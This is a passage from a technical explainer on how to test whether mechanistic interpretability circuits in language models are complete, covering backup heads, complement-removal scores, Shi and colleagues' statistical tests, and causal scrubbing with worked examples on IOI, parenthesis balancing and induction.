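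Their circuit for Llama-7B has 72 heads in four groups. Groups B and C find the position of the right object and pass it on, and the 40 heads of Group A use that position to fetch the object. The researchers could not establish the function of Group D, which feeds into Group C. They also traced separate circuits of 175 heads in two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. In each cell below, the model's accuracy comes first and the circuit's second.

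| Removed from both | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Random sets (average) | 0.11, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.12 |
| Group A | 0.19, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.21 | 0.51, 0.08 |
| Group B | 0.23, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.11 |
| Group C | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.06, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.07 |
| Group D | 0.58, 0.46 | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.68, 0.57 |

With nothing removed, all three circuits match their models almost perfectly. The clearest failure is Group A in FLoat-7B. After losing 68 heads that fetch the object, the model still answers about half the questions correctly, while the circuit's accuracy falls to 0.08. The researchers suggest either that other heads were fetching the object all along (active redundancy) or that backup heads took over (dormant backup). The score would be 0.43 in either case.

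The Llama-7B gaps are harder to interpret. Guessing among the seven objects would score about 0.14. Without Group A, the model scores 0.19, barely above that, and the circuit scores 0.00, so the circuit is probably not naming objects from the list at all. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the model's ability to limit its answers to listed objects, rather than a second mechanism for finding the right one.

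Removing random sets of components lowered Llama-7B's accuracy to 0.11 on average. With the circuit's accuracy at its floor of zero, the gap between the two could not exceed 0.11. The average score of 0.10 was therefore close to the largest possible after such heavy damage, even though it is small compared with the model's original accuracy of 0.66. Readers can see this because the researchers reported both accuracies.

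The way the researchers pruned the circuit could also have removed backups. They started with 90 heads and dropped any that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy after they removed a set K. For each head, K contained at most 30% of the other heads in its group. A backup that activates only after a larger loss would have looked useless in this test. The researchers also kept only heads that helped with the task, so they would have dropped any suppressors among the 90.

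### Fine-tuned versions of the IOI circuit

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* applied the criterion to IOI itself in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and traced a new circuit at each of seven stages. The model's logit difference rose from 6.32 after one epoch to 26.83 after 100. Each circuit recovered at least 98.4% of the model's logit difference at that stage, compared with 87% for the original circuit in the original model.

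The completeness tests on the fine-tuned models removed only whole classes of heads. The original IOI circuit had done well on the same test before the greedy search found a gap of 3.09, so good results from class removals don't rule out a similar gap in the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuned models also need a more careful search for backups. When the researchers ablated the name mover 9.9, self-repair was stronger in models with more fine-tuning, up to a point where the trend abruptly changed. They suspect that the number of backup name movers had grown. Some heads also changed class. Within three epochs, the backup head 10.10 became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. An analyst who kept the original classes would leave 10.10 in place when removing "the name movers", so the classes need checking at each stage.

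### The in-context learning circuit

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests completeness differently, mainly on Qwen3-4B, a model with roughly 4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The paper measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The intact model's margin is 0.55 with symbol labels such as "foo" and 1.14 with rarer made-up words.

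The researchers kept 79 heads and replaced the output of all other heads at the final position, where the model gives its answer. They report that the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. Their resampling figures give 59% for the rare words and 49% for the symbols. All heads ran normally at earlier positions, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them.

Whether the test worked depended on the replacement value. When the researchers used average outputs from ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. It did better only when they used averages from prompts with the same pair of labels.

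To find what was missing, they ablated the remaining heads one band of layers at a time, keeping the circuit whole:

| Layers in which they ablated the remaining heads | Change in margin, symbol labels | Change in margin, rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| 20–27 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| 28–35 | +0.09 | +0.17 |

These changes add up to −0.14 and −0.22, while ablating all the remaining heads together lowered the margin by 0.28 and 0.47. This gap would appear if heads in one band partly compensate for heads in another, but the separate and joint ablations may also have used different replacement values.

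A later screen on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", added 110 heads, bringing the circuit to 189. On its own, this circuit outscores the intact model by 0.89 with symbol labels and by 1.26 with rare labels. The researchers conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It would be incomplete by Wang and colleagues' score, which includes differences in either direction. Even with nothing removed from the circuit, the gap is larger than the model's entire margin for both kinds of label.

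None of these experiments removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model. The band-by-band test leaves the circuit whole, which corresponds to K = ∅. The paper's other completeness test checks whether groups of heads selected on one batch of prompts have the same effect on a fresh batch. This guards against selecting heads by chance but does not test for backups outside the circuit.

The researchers also did not run the conditional minimality test, as they acknowledge. Removing any single head from the intact Qwen model lowered the margin by at most 0.14, so they describe the heads as populations without claiming that each one is necessary. They could have removed other heads first under Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion. A result from Llama-3.2-3B suggests that this could matter. Removing any one of 288 heads changed the margin by at most 0.12, but removing 24 heads that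 push against the most recent label raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

### Errors that the IOI circuit does not reproduce

Average performance can also hide omissions that affect only a few prompts. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in fewer than 1% of IOI sentences, so a circuit that got all of those sentences right would disagree with the model on them but could still closely match its average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested for this by measuring agreement between circuit and model separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

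The model made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit still scored highly on the usual average, recovering 95.6% of the model's logit difference, where ablating everything gives zero. A rule that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

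Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors were just close calls that any small disturbance would flip. They paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of those correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so closeness explains little of the difference.

The rarity of errors explains only part of why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the language model Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples that an automated method used to build a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors. For IOI, giving errors half the total weight during an automated search raised agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

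Zhang and colleagues then tried restoring heads to the original 26-head circuit. They searched over 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position in the sentence, such as that of the correct name. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors, and penalised large extensions and any loss of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct answers.

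The final extension had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 model errors, it raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%. Pushing the original circuit's answers towards the subject by a fixed amount reproduced 20.4%, so a general bias towards the wrong name does not explain the result.

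The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original did, but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so total agreement with the model rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit used in the search.

Zhang and colleagues did not show that the restored heads are backups, and they ran no matched removals. The errors occur in the intact model, so the omitted computations that produce them must already be active there. A fully dormant backup contributes nothing in the intact model, so comparing errors would not find it.

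The researchers traced two routes by which the omitted heads produce errors. One involves the object in the sentence. For example, after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during this swap eliminated 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through heads that were already in the circuit.

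The other route starts in the first layer, where five heads alter the representation of the correct name before the name movers read it. Transferring the resulting change in the name movers' keys to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Two of these five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the 26-head circuit as duplicate token heads, but the circuit kept their outputs only at the second mention of the subject, not at the position of the correct name. Comparing lists of heads would not reveal this omission.

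## Removing the whole circuit and testing what is left

Matched removals are even less practical for newer circuits, many of which have thousands of edges. A circuit of 5,000 edges has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with more than 1,500 digits, so any feasible sample covers a tiny fraction of them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires enumerating every subset, and they designed their own tests to avoid searching over subsets.

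Many researchers now run only the K = C test, which removes the whole circuit and measures how well the rest of the model does the task. Some papers call this test completeness, while others call it necessity or comprehensiveness.

### Scoring the complement

The complement's raw performance means little without a scale. Marks and colleagues (2025) used a normalised score in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where the units of a circuit are features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's activations. Applied to the complement, the score is

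[F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

A score of 0 means the complement does no better than a model with everything ablated, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the intact model. The formula is the usual normalised faithfulness score with the complement in place of the circuit. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) replaces F(∅) with the model's performance on a corrupted prompt, which is a copy of the original without the cue that determines the answer. The two versions agree if all the ablation's replacement values come from the corrupted prompt, because ablating everything is then the same as running the model on that prompt.

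The score can go below 0 or above 1, and it becomes erratic when F(M) and F(∅) are close together. On one marketing question, the model's performance differed by only 0.12 between the original and corrupted prompts, and a circuit that overshot the model by 0.14 scored 2.15. Wu and Barez therefore use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), where X is the circuit or complement under test:

NDF(X) = 1 − min(|F(M) − F(X)| / |F(M) − F(∅)|, 1)

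NDF always lies between 0 and 1, but it discards information that matters for completeness. Suppose the intact model scores 3 and the fully ablated model scores 0.

| Performance of the complement | Normalised score | NDF |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier circuit {A}. In the last row, the complement does the task better than the whole model, which could happen if the circuit contained strong suppressors. Its NDF equals that of a complement that can't do the task at all.

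### Circuits for single prompts

In a paper first released in September 2025, Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, which they call query circuits. They scored every edge by its approximate effect on the answer and kept the highest-scoring ones. They repeated this with scores from nine paraphrases of the prompt and selected whichever of the ten circuits had the best NDF. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) reached an average NDF of about 0.6.

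The complements scored low throughout. On MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, their NDF was around 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as for random circuits. Wu and Barez attribute the nonzero scores to the corrupted prompts, which still list the answer options. The model spreads probability over these options even without the question, and in a few cases the result falls near the original answer.

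However, the complements scored just as low when a weaker search method had produced the circuits, including circuits that recovered little of the model's performance. According to Wu and Barez, neither the circuit nor its complement then contains a working combination of edges. Removing a circuit that contains half of a mechanism disables the other half, so removing a bad circuit can lower the complement's score as much as removing a good one. A low complement score is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless the circuit also performs well on its own.

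### Copying circuits that collapse completely

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper collapse. It studies a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model must continue with the target word.

The researchers found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that goes through the edges and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the model's output. They ran it under five conditions. Four used words from different frequency ranges, and the fifth used a mixture. They did three runs per condition in each model and obtained 75 circuits. To remove a circuit, they replaced the values its edges carried with those from a prompt that had random words in place of the repeated ones.

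After the whole circuit was removed, accuracy was 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six, the model got at most one of 225 test prompts right, or 0.44%. When intact, the four larger models had answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly.

Accuracy can miss backups, though, because it counts only whether the target is the model's first choice out of the whole vocabulary. If an omitted backup raised the target from thousandth place to second, accuracy would still be 0%, but a measure based on logits would show the change.

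The 75 circuits are also direct evidence that a circuit can pass this test while leaving out edges that help with the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Pairs of runs on words of the same frequency range in the largest model had an average index of 0.385. Removing either circuit in such a pair reduces accuracy to roughly zero, even though each lacks about 44% of the other's edges if the two are the same size.

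Some of the omitted edges do contribute. The researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition. Accuracy rose on every condition, almost as much on the other four as on the one the edges came from. The added edges alone scored 0%. They can help a working mechanism but can't replace it, so the removal test does not detect them.

These edges are probably interchangeable with others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that do the same computation, and that finding one does not identify a unique mechanism.

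### Deleting a circuit and searching again

Another way to look for backups is to delete the circuit and run the search again on what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) does this for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. A model should favour a noun such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and one such as "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

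They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B in four steps:

1. Score the edges with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing each one, and take the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. This took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models.
2. Ablate the highest-scoring edges cumulatively to find a small core that the behaviour depends on. Removing 20 edges was enough to bring faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models.
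3. Delete either this core or the full circuit from the graph.
4. Run the search again on the remaining edges and measure how faithful the resulting circuits are.

Punzo and colleagues found no strong backup circuit after either deletion. They take this as further evidence that the edges are necessary.

A second search can reveal backups that the plain removal test misses. If the complement contains a backup and a suppressor that cancels it, the complement as a whole fails at the task, but a circuit with only the backup's edges would succeed. The search may still miss a backup.

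Deleting the circuit can cut off a backup's inputs. One of the highest-scoring edges in the animacy circuits carries the input tokens to the MLP in the first layer. Punzo and colleagues think this MLP prepares information about the verb for later layers. Deleting the edge would also deprive a backup in those layers of that information, just as the earlier head B stays inactive without its signal from U.

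The redundancy may also be spread over many edges, each with a small effect. A search that ranks edges individually and favors small circuits is poorly suited to finding such a set. Wu and Barez used the same scoring method and found that it does not account for interactions between edges. On MMLU questions, the standard search needed 200,000 edges to reach the NDF that their own sampling method reached with 5,000. Averaging the scores over many prompts, as in the animacy study, reduces noise, but each edge is still scored separately.

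Punzo and colleagues caution that their circuits are not complete or unique descriptions of the models' computation. This was clearest in a transfer test that changed both the sentences and the kind of noun to predict, where the GPT-2 circuit's accuracy was 0.05, compared with 0.86 for the full model. The model therefore also processes animacy outside the circuit, even though the researchers found no strong backup when they deleted the circuit and searched again on the original task.

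### Controls for general damage

A model may fail after losing a circuit simply because it has lost too much of its network. The usual control is to remove a random set of the same size. In the animacy study, removing random sets of edges, or other groups of 20 edges with lower scores, did no comparable damage, so the number of edges removed can't alone explain the collapse.

A size-matched control does not show that the circuit is specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds a second control, the circuits of other tasks. The researchers worked with five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores, and a task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. They then measured two differences in accuracy:

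- **Against random units:** the loss from ablating the task's circuit, minus the loss from ablating an equally large random set with the same mix of heads and MLPs, taken from outside the circuit.
- **Against other tasks:** the loss from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average loss on the same task from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The researchers call this the specificity gap.

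They ran the experiment with two kinds of unit, whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and individual neurons within the MLPs. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and a related method called relevance patching.

| Units in the circuit | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

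For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLPs did clearly more damage than ablating random components. But when circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The circuits' components mattered mostly because every task needed them. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The conclusions also held under mean ablation.

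The removal test can miss backups when the circuit includes components that every task needs. Removing the circuit then also disables any backup that depends on those components, so the rest of the model fails at the task whether or not it contains a backup.

The researchers also separated the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those in only one. Ablating only the exclusive components usually hurt other tasks as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, because ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. This selective drop is more informative, since much of what the other tasks need still works.

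The neuron circuits raise the opposite problem, which is how to interpret performance that survives ablation. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so something outside the circuit must be enough for the task. It could be a dormant backup, an active duplicate, or the main mechanism itself, and the result doesn't show which. The main mechanism seems likely here, because Wang and colleagues traced IOI in GPT-2 small mainly to attention heads, which a neuron circuit can't include.

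### Five statistical tests

Shi and colleagues developed five hypothesis tests for evaluating circuits. A hypothesis test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be improbable under it. Three of the tests are strict and compare the circuit with an ideal, while the other two are weaker and compare it with random circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|
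| Equivalence | The probability that the circuit outscores the model on a prompt is within ε of ½ | Retained |
| Independence | The complement's score is statistically independent of the model's score | Retained |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a random added edge does, with probability above q* | Retained for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit with probability below q* | Rejected |
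| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit with probability at most q* | Rejected |

They set ε to 0.1, q* to 0.9 and the significance level to 0.05. According to the caption of their results table, a tick means the null was rejected, but for the strict tests the good outcome is a retained null, as they confirm for independence in their appendix.

A circuit passes a strict test when there is too little evidence against it, which is more likely with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

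#### The independence test, step by step

The independence test is a stricter form of whole-circuit removal. If the circuit does all the work, the complement's score should carry no information about how well the intact model does on the same prompt. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Ablate the circuit and record the complement's score on each of n prompts.
2. Record the intact model's score on the same prompts.
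3. Calculate how strongly the two lists depend on each other, using the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).
4. Shuffle the model's scores so that they no longer line up with the right prompts, and calculate HSIC again. Repeat this many times.
5. Find the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the original lists. This share is the p-value, and if it is below 0.05, reject independence.

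HSIC compares prompts in pairs. The n × n matrix K contains the similarity of the complement's scores for every pair of prompts, and L contains the same for the model's scores. A common estimate is HSIC = tr(KHLH)/n², where H is a matrix that subtracts the averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The value is high if pairs of prompts with similar complement scores also tend to have similar model scores. Unlike ordinary correlation, HSIC can detect relationships that don't follow a straight line.

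Shuffling keeps both sets of scores but breaks any link between them, so it shows how high HSIC gets by chance. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a higher HSIC than the original data, the p-value is 0.01.

A circuit can pass the independence test even if its complement can still do the task. For example, an omitted backup might restore a logit difference of about 2.5 on every prompt, with small variations unrelated to the intact model's score. A circuit can also fail the test when its complement has lost the task, because the complement may still score slightly higher on prompts with certain names, as the intact model does. The test is therefore best read alongside the complement's average performance.

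#### The other four tests

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. This means a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails completely, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the other half passes.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times per circuit, then compared the results with the change from removing each real edge, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of edges tested.

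Unlike Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, this test removes each edge while the rest of the circuit is working. The edges of a fully dormant backup would therefore look unnecessary, so adding a backup to make a circuit complete could make the circuit fail this test for minimality.

The sufficiency test draws 100 random circuits and counts how many are less faithful than the circuit under test. With q* at 0.9, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass. Passing is harder when the random circuits are larger, because a large one may contain the whole circuit under test by chance.

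Partial necessity applies the same count to removal, so it has a built-in control for general damage. The random circuits can come from the complement or from the whole model. Those from the whole model may include some of the circuit's own edges, which makes the test harder to pass.

#### Which circuits passed

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two belong to small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of a given token. The induction circuit, in a two-layer transformer, continues a repeated sequence. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted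 from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

In the table, the percentage under equivalence is the share of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model, and the figure under independence is the p-value. The entry under sufficiency is the size, relative to the model, of the random circuits that the circuit still outperformed. Partial necessity has two results, the first against random circuits drawn from the complement and the second against random circuits drawn from the whole model.

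| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Sufficiency | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass | Pass at 30% | Pass, pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail | Pass at 90% | Pass, pass |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail | Pass at 90% | Pass, pass |
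| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Disputed | Pass at 30% | Pass, fail |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. According to the main text, the circuit passes the minimality test. According to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the random ones.

The circuits found in trained models are clearly better than random ones, but only the induction circuit passes the independence test. That pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the induction dataset contains only 40 text sequences. The failures are also hard to interpret as signs of a backup, because HSIC was 0.001 or less for every circuit, including those that failed. The test detected a dependence in those circuits but did not show that it matters for the task.

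Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in GPT-2's greater-than circuit without loss of faithfulness, and about 20% of the edges in its IOI circuit with little effect. Some of the removable IOI edges may belong to backup heads.

### When removing everything does less damage

Shi and colleagues found that for the IOI and greater-than circuits, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement values came from prompts with different names or years, but not when they were zero. They conclude that removal results are not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from such prompts.

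For IOI, the likely reason is that the heads outside the circuit favour the wrong name once the circuit is removed, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found. Shi and colleagues measure damage as distance from the intact model's score, so a complement that favours the wrong answer counts as more damaged than a model with no preference. This preference for the wrong name may also explain why the IOI circuit failed the independence test. The remaining heads no longer help with the task, but they still respond to the names in the prompt, as the intact model does.

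Removing the whole IOI circuit leaves no useful performance, so an analyst who used only this test would find no sign of a missing backup. But Wang and colleagues' greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 after removing only parts of the same circuit. The two groups used different replacement values, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Still, we would expect this contrast if the omitted components, like the earlier head B, needed input from the circuit. For the same reason, removing the whole circuit can't reveal a missing edge that works only in combination with edges inside it.

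## Causal scrubbing and dormant backups

Matched removals and whole-circuit removal test which components a behaviour needs, but not what information those components carry. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a method that tests both. The researcher first writes down a precise hypothesis about how the model works. An algorithm then finds the activations that could be swapped between inputs without affecting the behaviour if the hypothesis were true, and makes as many of those swaps as it can at once. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

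### A hypothesis as two graphs and a correspondence

A hypothesis has three parts:

- **G, the model graph.** This describes the model's actual computation, from the input to the quantity under study, usually the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are). The researcher may merge many computations into one node or split one head's output into several terms, as long as G gives the same result as the model on every input in the dataset.
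- **I, the interpretation graph.** Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
- **c, the correspondence.** This pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge between two nodes, G must have one between their partners.

If c pairs a node of I with a node of G, the G node's activation should represent the I node's value. Unpaired nodes of G should be irrelevant to the behaviour.

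The correspondence doesn't specify how an activation encodes a value, so the algorithm tests the weaker claim that if two inputs give a node of I the same value, the activations they produce at the corresponding node of G should be interchangeable.

### The algorithm on a small example

The algorithm starts at the output of G and works back towards the input:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct label.
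2. At the current node, look at each node of G that feeds into it.
3. If the hypothesis treats that feeding node as relevant, draw a new input at random from those that give its partner in I the same value as the current reference does. Go to the feeding node and repeat from step 2, with the new input as the reference.
4. If the hypothesis treats the feeding node as irrelevant, use its activation on a random input. All the irrelevant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
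5. Compute the current node from the activations collected in this way.
6. Compare the final output with the label from step 1. Repeat the whole procedure many times and average the loss.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each process the numbers and feed into node D, which gives the answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. C is irrelevant. Suppose the correct label follows the same rule and the reference input is (5, 6, 7), so the label is yes. One run might go as follows:

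| Node | What the new input must share with the reference | Input drawn | What the node does |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The answer yes, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | Waits for A, B and C |
| A | A first number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) | Receives 4 as its first number and outputs yes |
| B | A second number of 3 or less, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) | Receives 3 as its second number and outputs no |
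| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 2) | Outputs whatever it normally would for this input |

A's other two numbers come from another random input, because only the first should affect A's output. Likewise, B's first and third numbers come from a random input, because only the second should affect B's output. D then combines a yes, a no and an arbitrary value from C. If the hypothesis is right, D outputs yes, which matches the label, even though the run mixes numbers from several inputs.

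If B instead checks the third number, the random third number will sometimes make B output yes when the first two numbers are both small. D will then output yes where the label is no, and the loss will rise.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, has a slightly different version of step 3 in its code. There, the inputs drawn for A and B only have to agree with the reference on D's answer, so A could receive (0, 8, 1) and B could receive (8, 0, 1). Both would output no, and D would give the wrong answer even though the hypothesis is true. The paper's prose and the code in Redwood Research's post have the correct condition.

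The algorithm treats G as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. If a node feeds into two others, the algorithm computes it twice, possibly from different inputs. This lets a researcher test claims about individual paths. In the worst case, however, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, as Redwood Research confirmed when a reader asked.

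### The share of loss recovered

Chan and colleagues put the result on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_scrubbed is the average loss from the algorithm. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct labels, which makes them unrelated to the model's outputs. A hypothesis that preserves the model's performance scores 100%, and one that does no better than shuffling scores 0%. Scores can also fall outside this range.

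A high score is hard to interpret unless we know how much the hypothesis allowed the algorithm to change. Under the trivial hypothesis that the whole model computes the right answer, the algorithm can only swap outputs between inputs with the same label, so the loss stays the same and the score is 100%. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and usually scores lower. Researchers therefore have to weigh specificity against score, much as Wang and colleagues weighed completeness against minimality.

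### Parenthesis balancing

The first case study used a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, trained to tell whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On the random sequences used for the tests, it was right 99.99% of the time and had a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30.

Earlier work had suggested that the model uses two tests. The count test checks that the sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon test reads from right to left and checks that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 seemed to output the result of the count test, and head 2.1 that of the horizon test. Head 0.0 supplied both tests with the proportion of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the sequence.

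To test the simplest version, the algorithm used five inputs at a time. The reference supplied the label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each received a different input with the same count result as the reference, head 2.1 received one with the same horizon result, and everything else received a random input. Chan and colleagues then refined the hypothesis in steps:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
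|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b. As 1a, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a. As 1b, with the sources that 1.0 and 2.0 use | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b. As 2a, with a formula for how head 0.0 encodes the proportion | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a. As 1b, with the input to 2.1 split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
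| 3b. As 3a, with a more accurate account of head 0.0's attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c. As 3a, with each position's input split into four separately drawn parts | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| 3d. As 3a, with each position's input split into two separately drawn parts | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 4. 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The drop from 1b to 3a shows how severe the method can be. A signal of imbalance from any one position is enough for head 2.1 to mark the sequence as unbalanced, and hypothesis 3a allows up to 40 positions to come from different inputs. If one of those inputs carries a signal that the hypothesis does not account for, the model wrongly answers "unbalanced".

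Head 2.0 often detected sequences that failed only the horizon test, although the hypothesis assigned that role to head 2.1. Chan and colleagues had some evidence that head 1.1 detects some of these failures and passes the information to head 2.0. Hypothesis 2a treats this possible second route as irrelevant, which probably accounts for part of its extra loss.

The percentages are easy to overrate because shuffled labels are a very weak baseline. About 26% of the sequences are balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, assuming natural logarithms, which is 87% recovered under the formula. Hypothesis 4 does worse, at 72%. It does keep some information about the sequence, because its accuracy is 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Chan and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled labels give a higher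 loss than an uninformed guess. They chose shuffled labels as the baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses.

### Induction in a two-layer model

The second case study concerned induction, which continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and predicts it as the next token. Chan and colleagues studied two such heads, 1.5 and 1.6, in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used web text and kept only predictions that followed tokens for which induction often helps.

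They also changed the zero point of the scale. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. Running only the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213, which they defined as 0%. The percentages below are therefore shares of this 0.053 difference and aren't comparable with those for parentheses.

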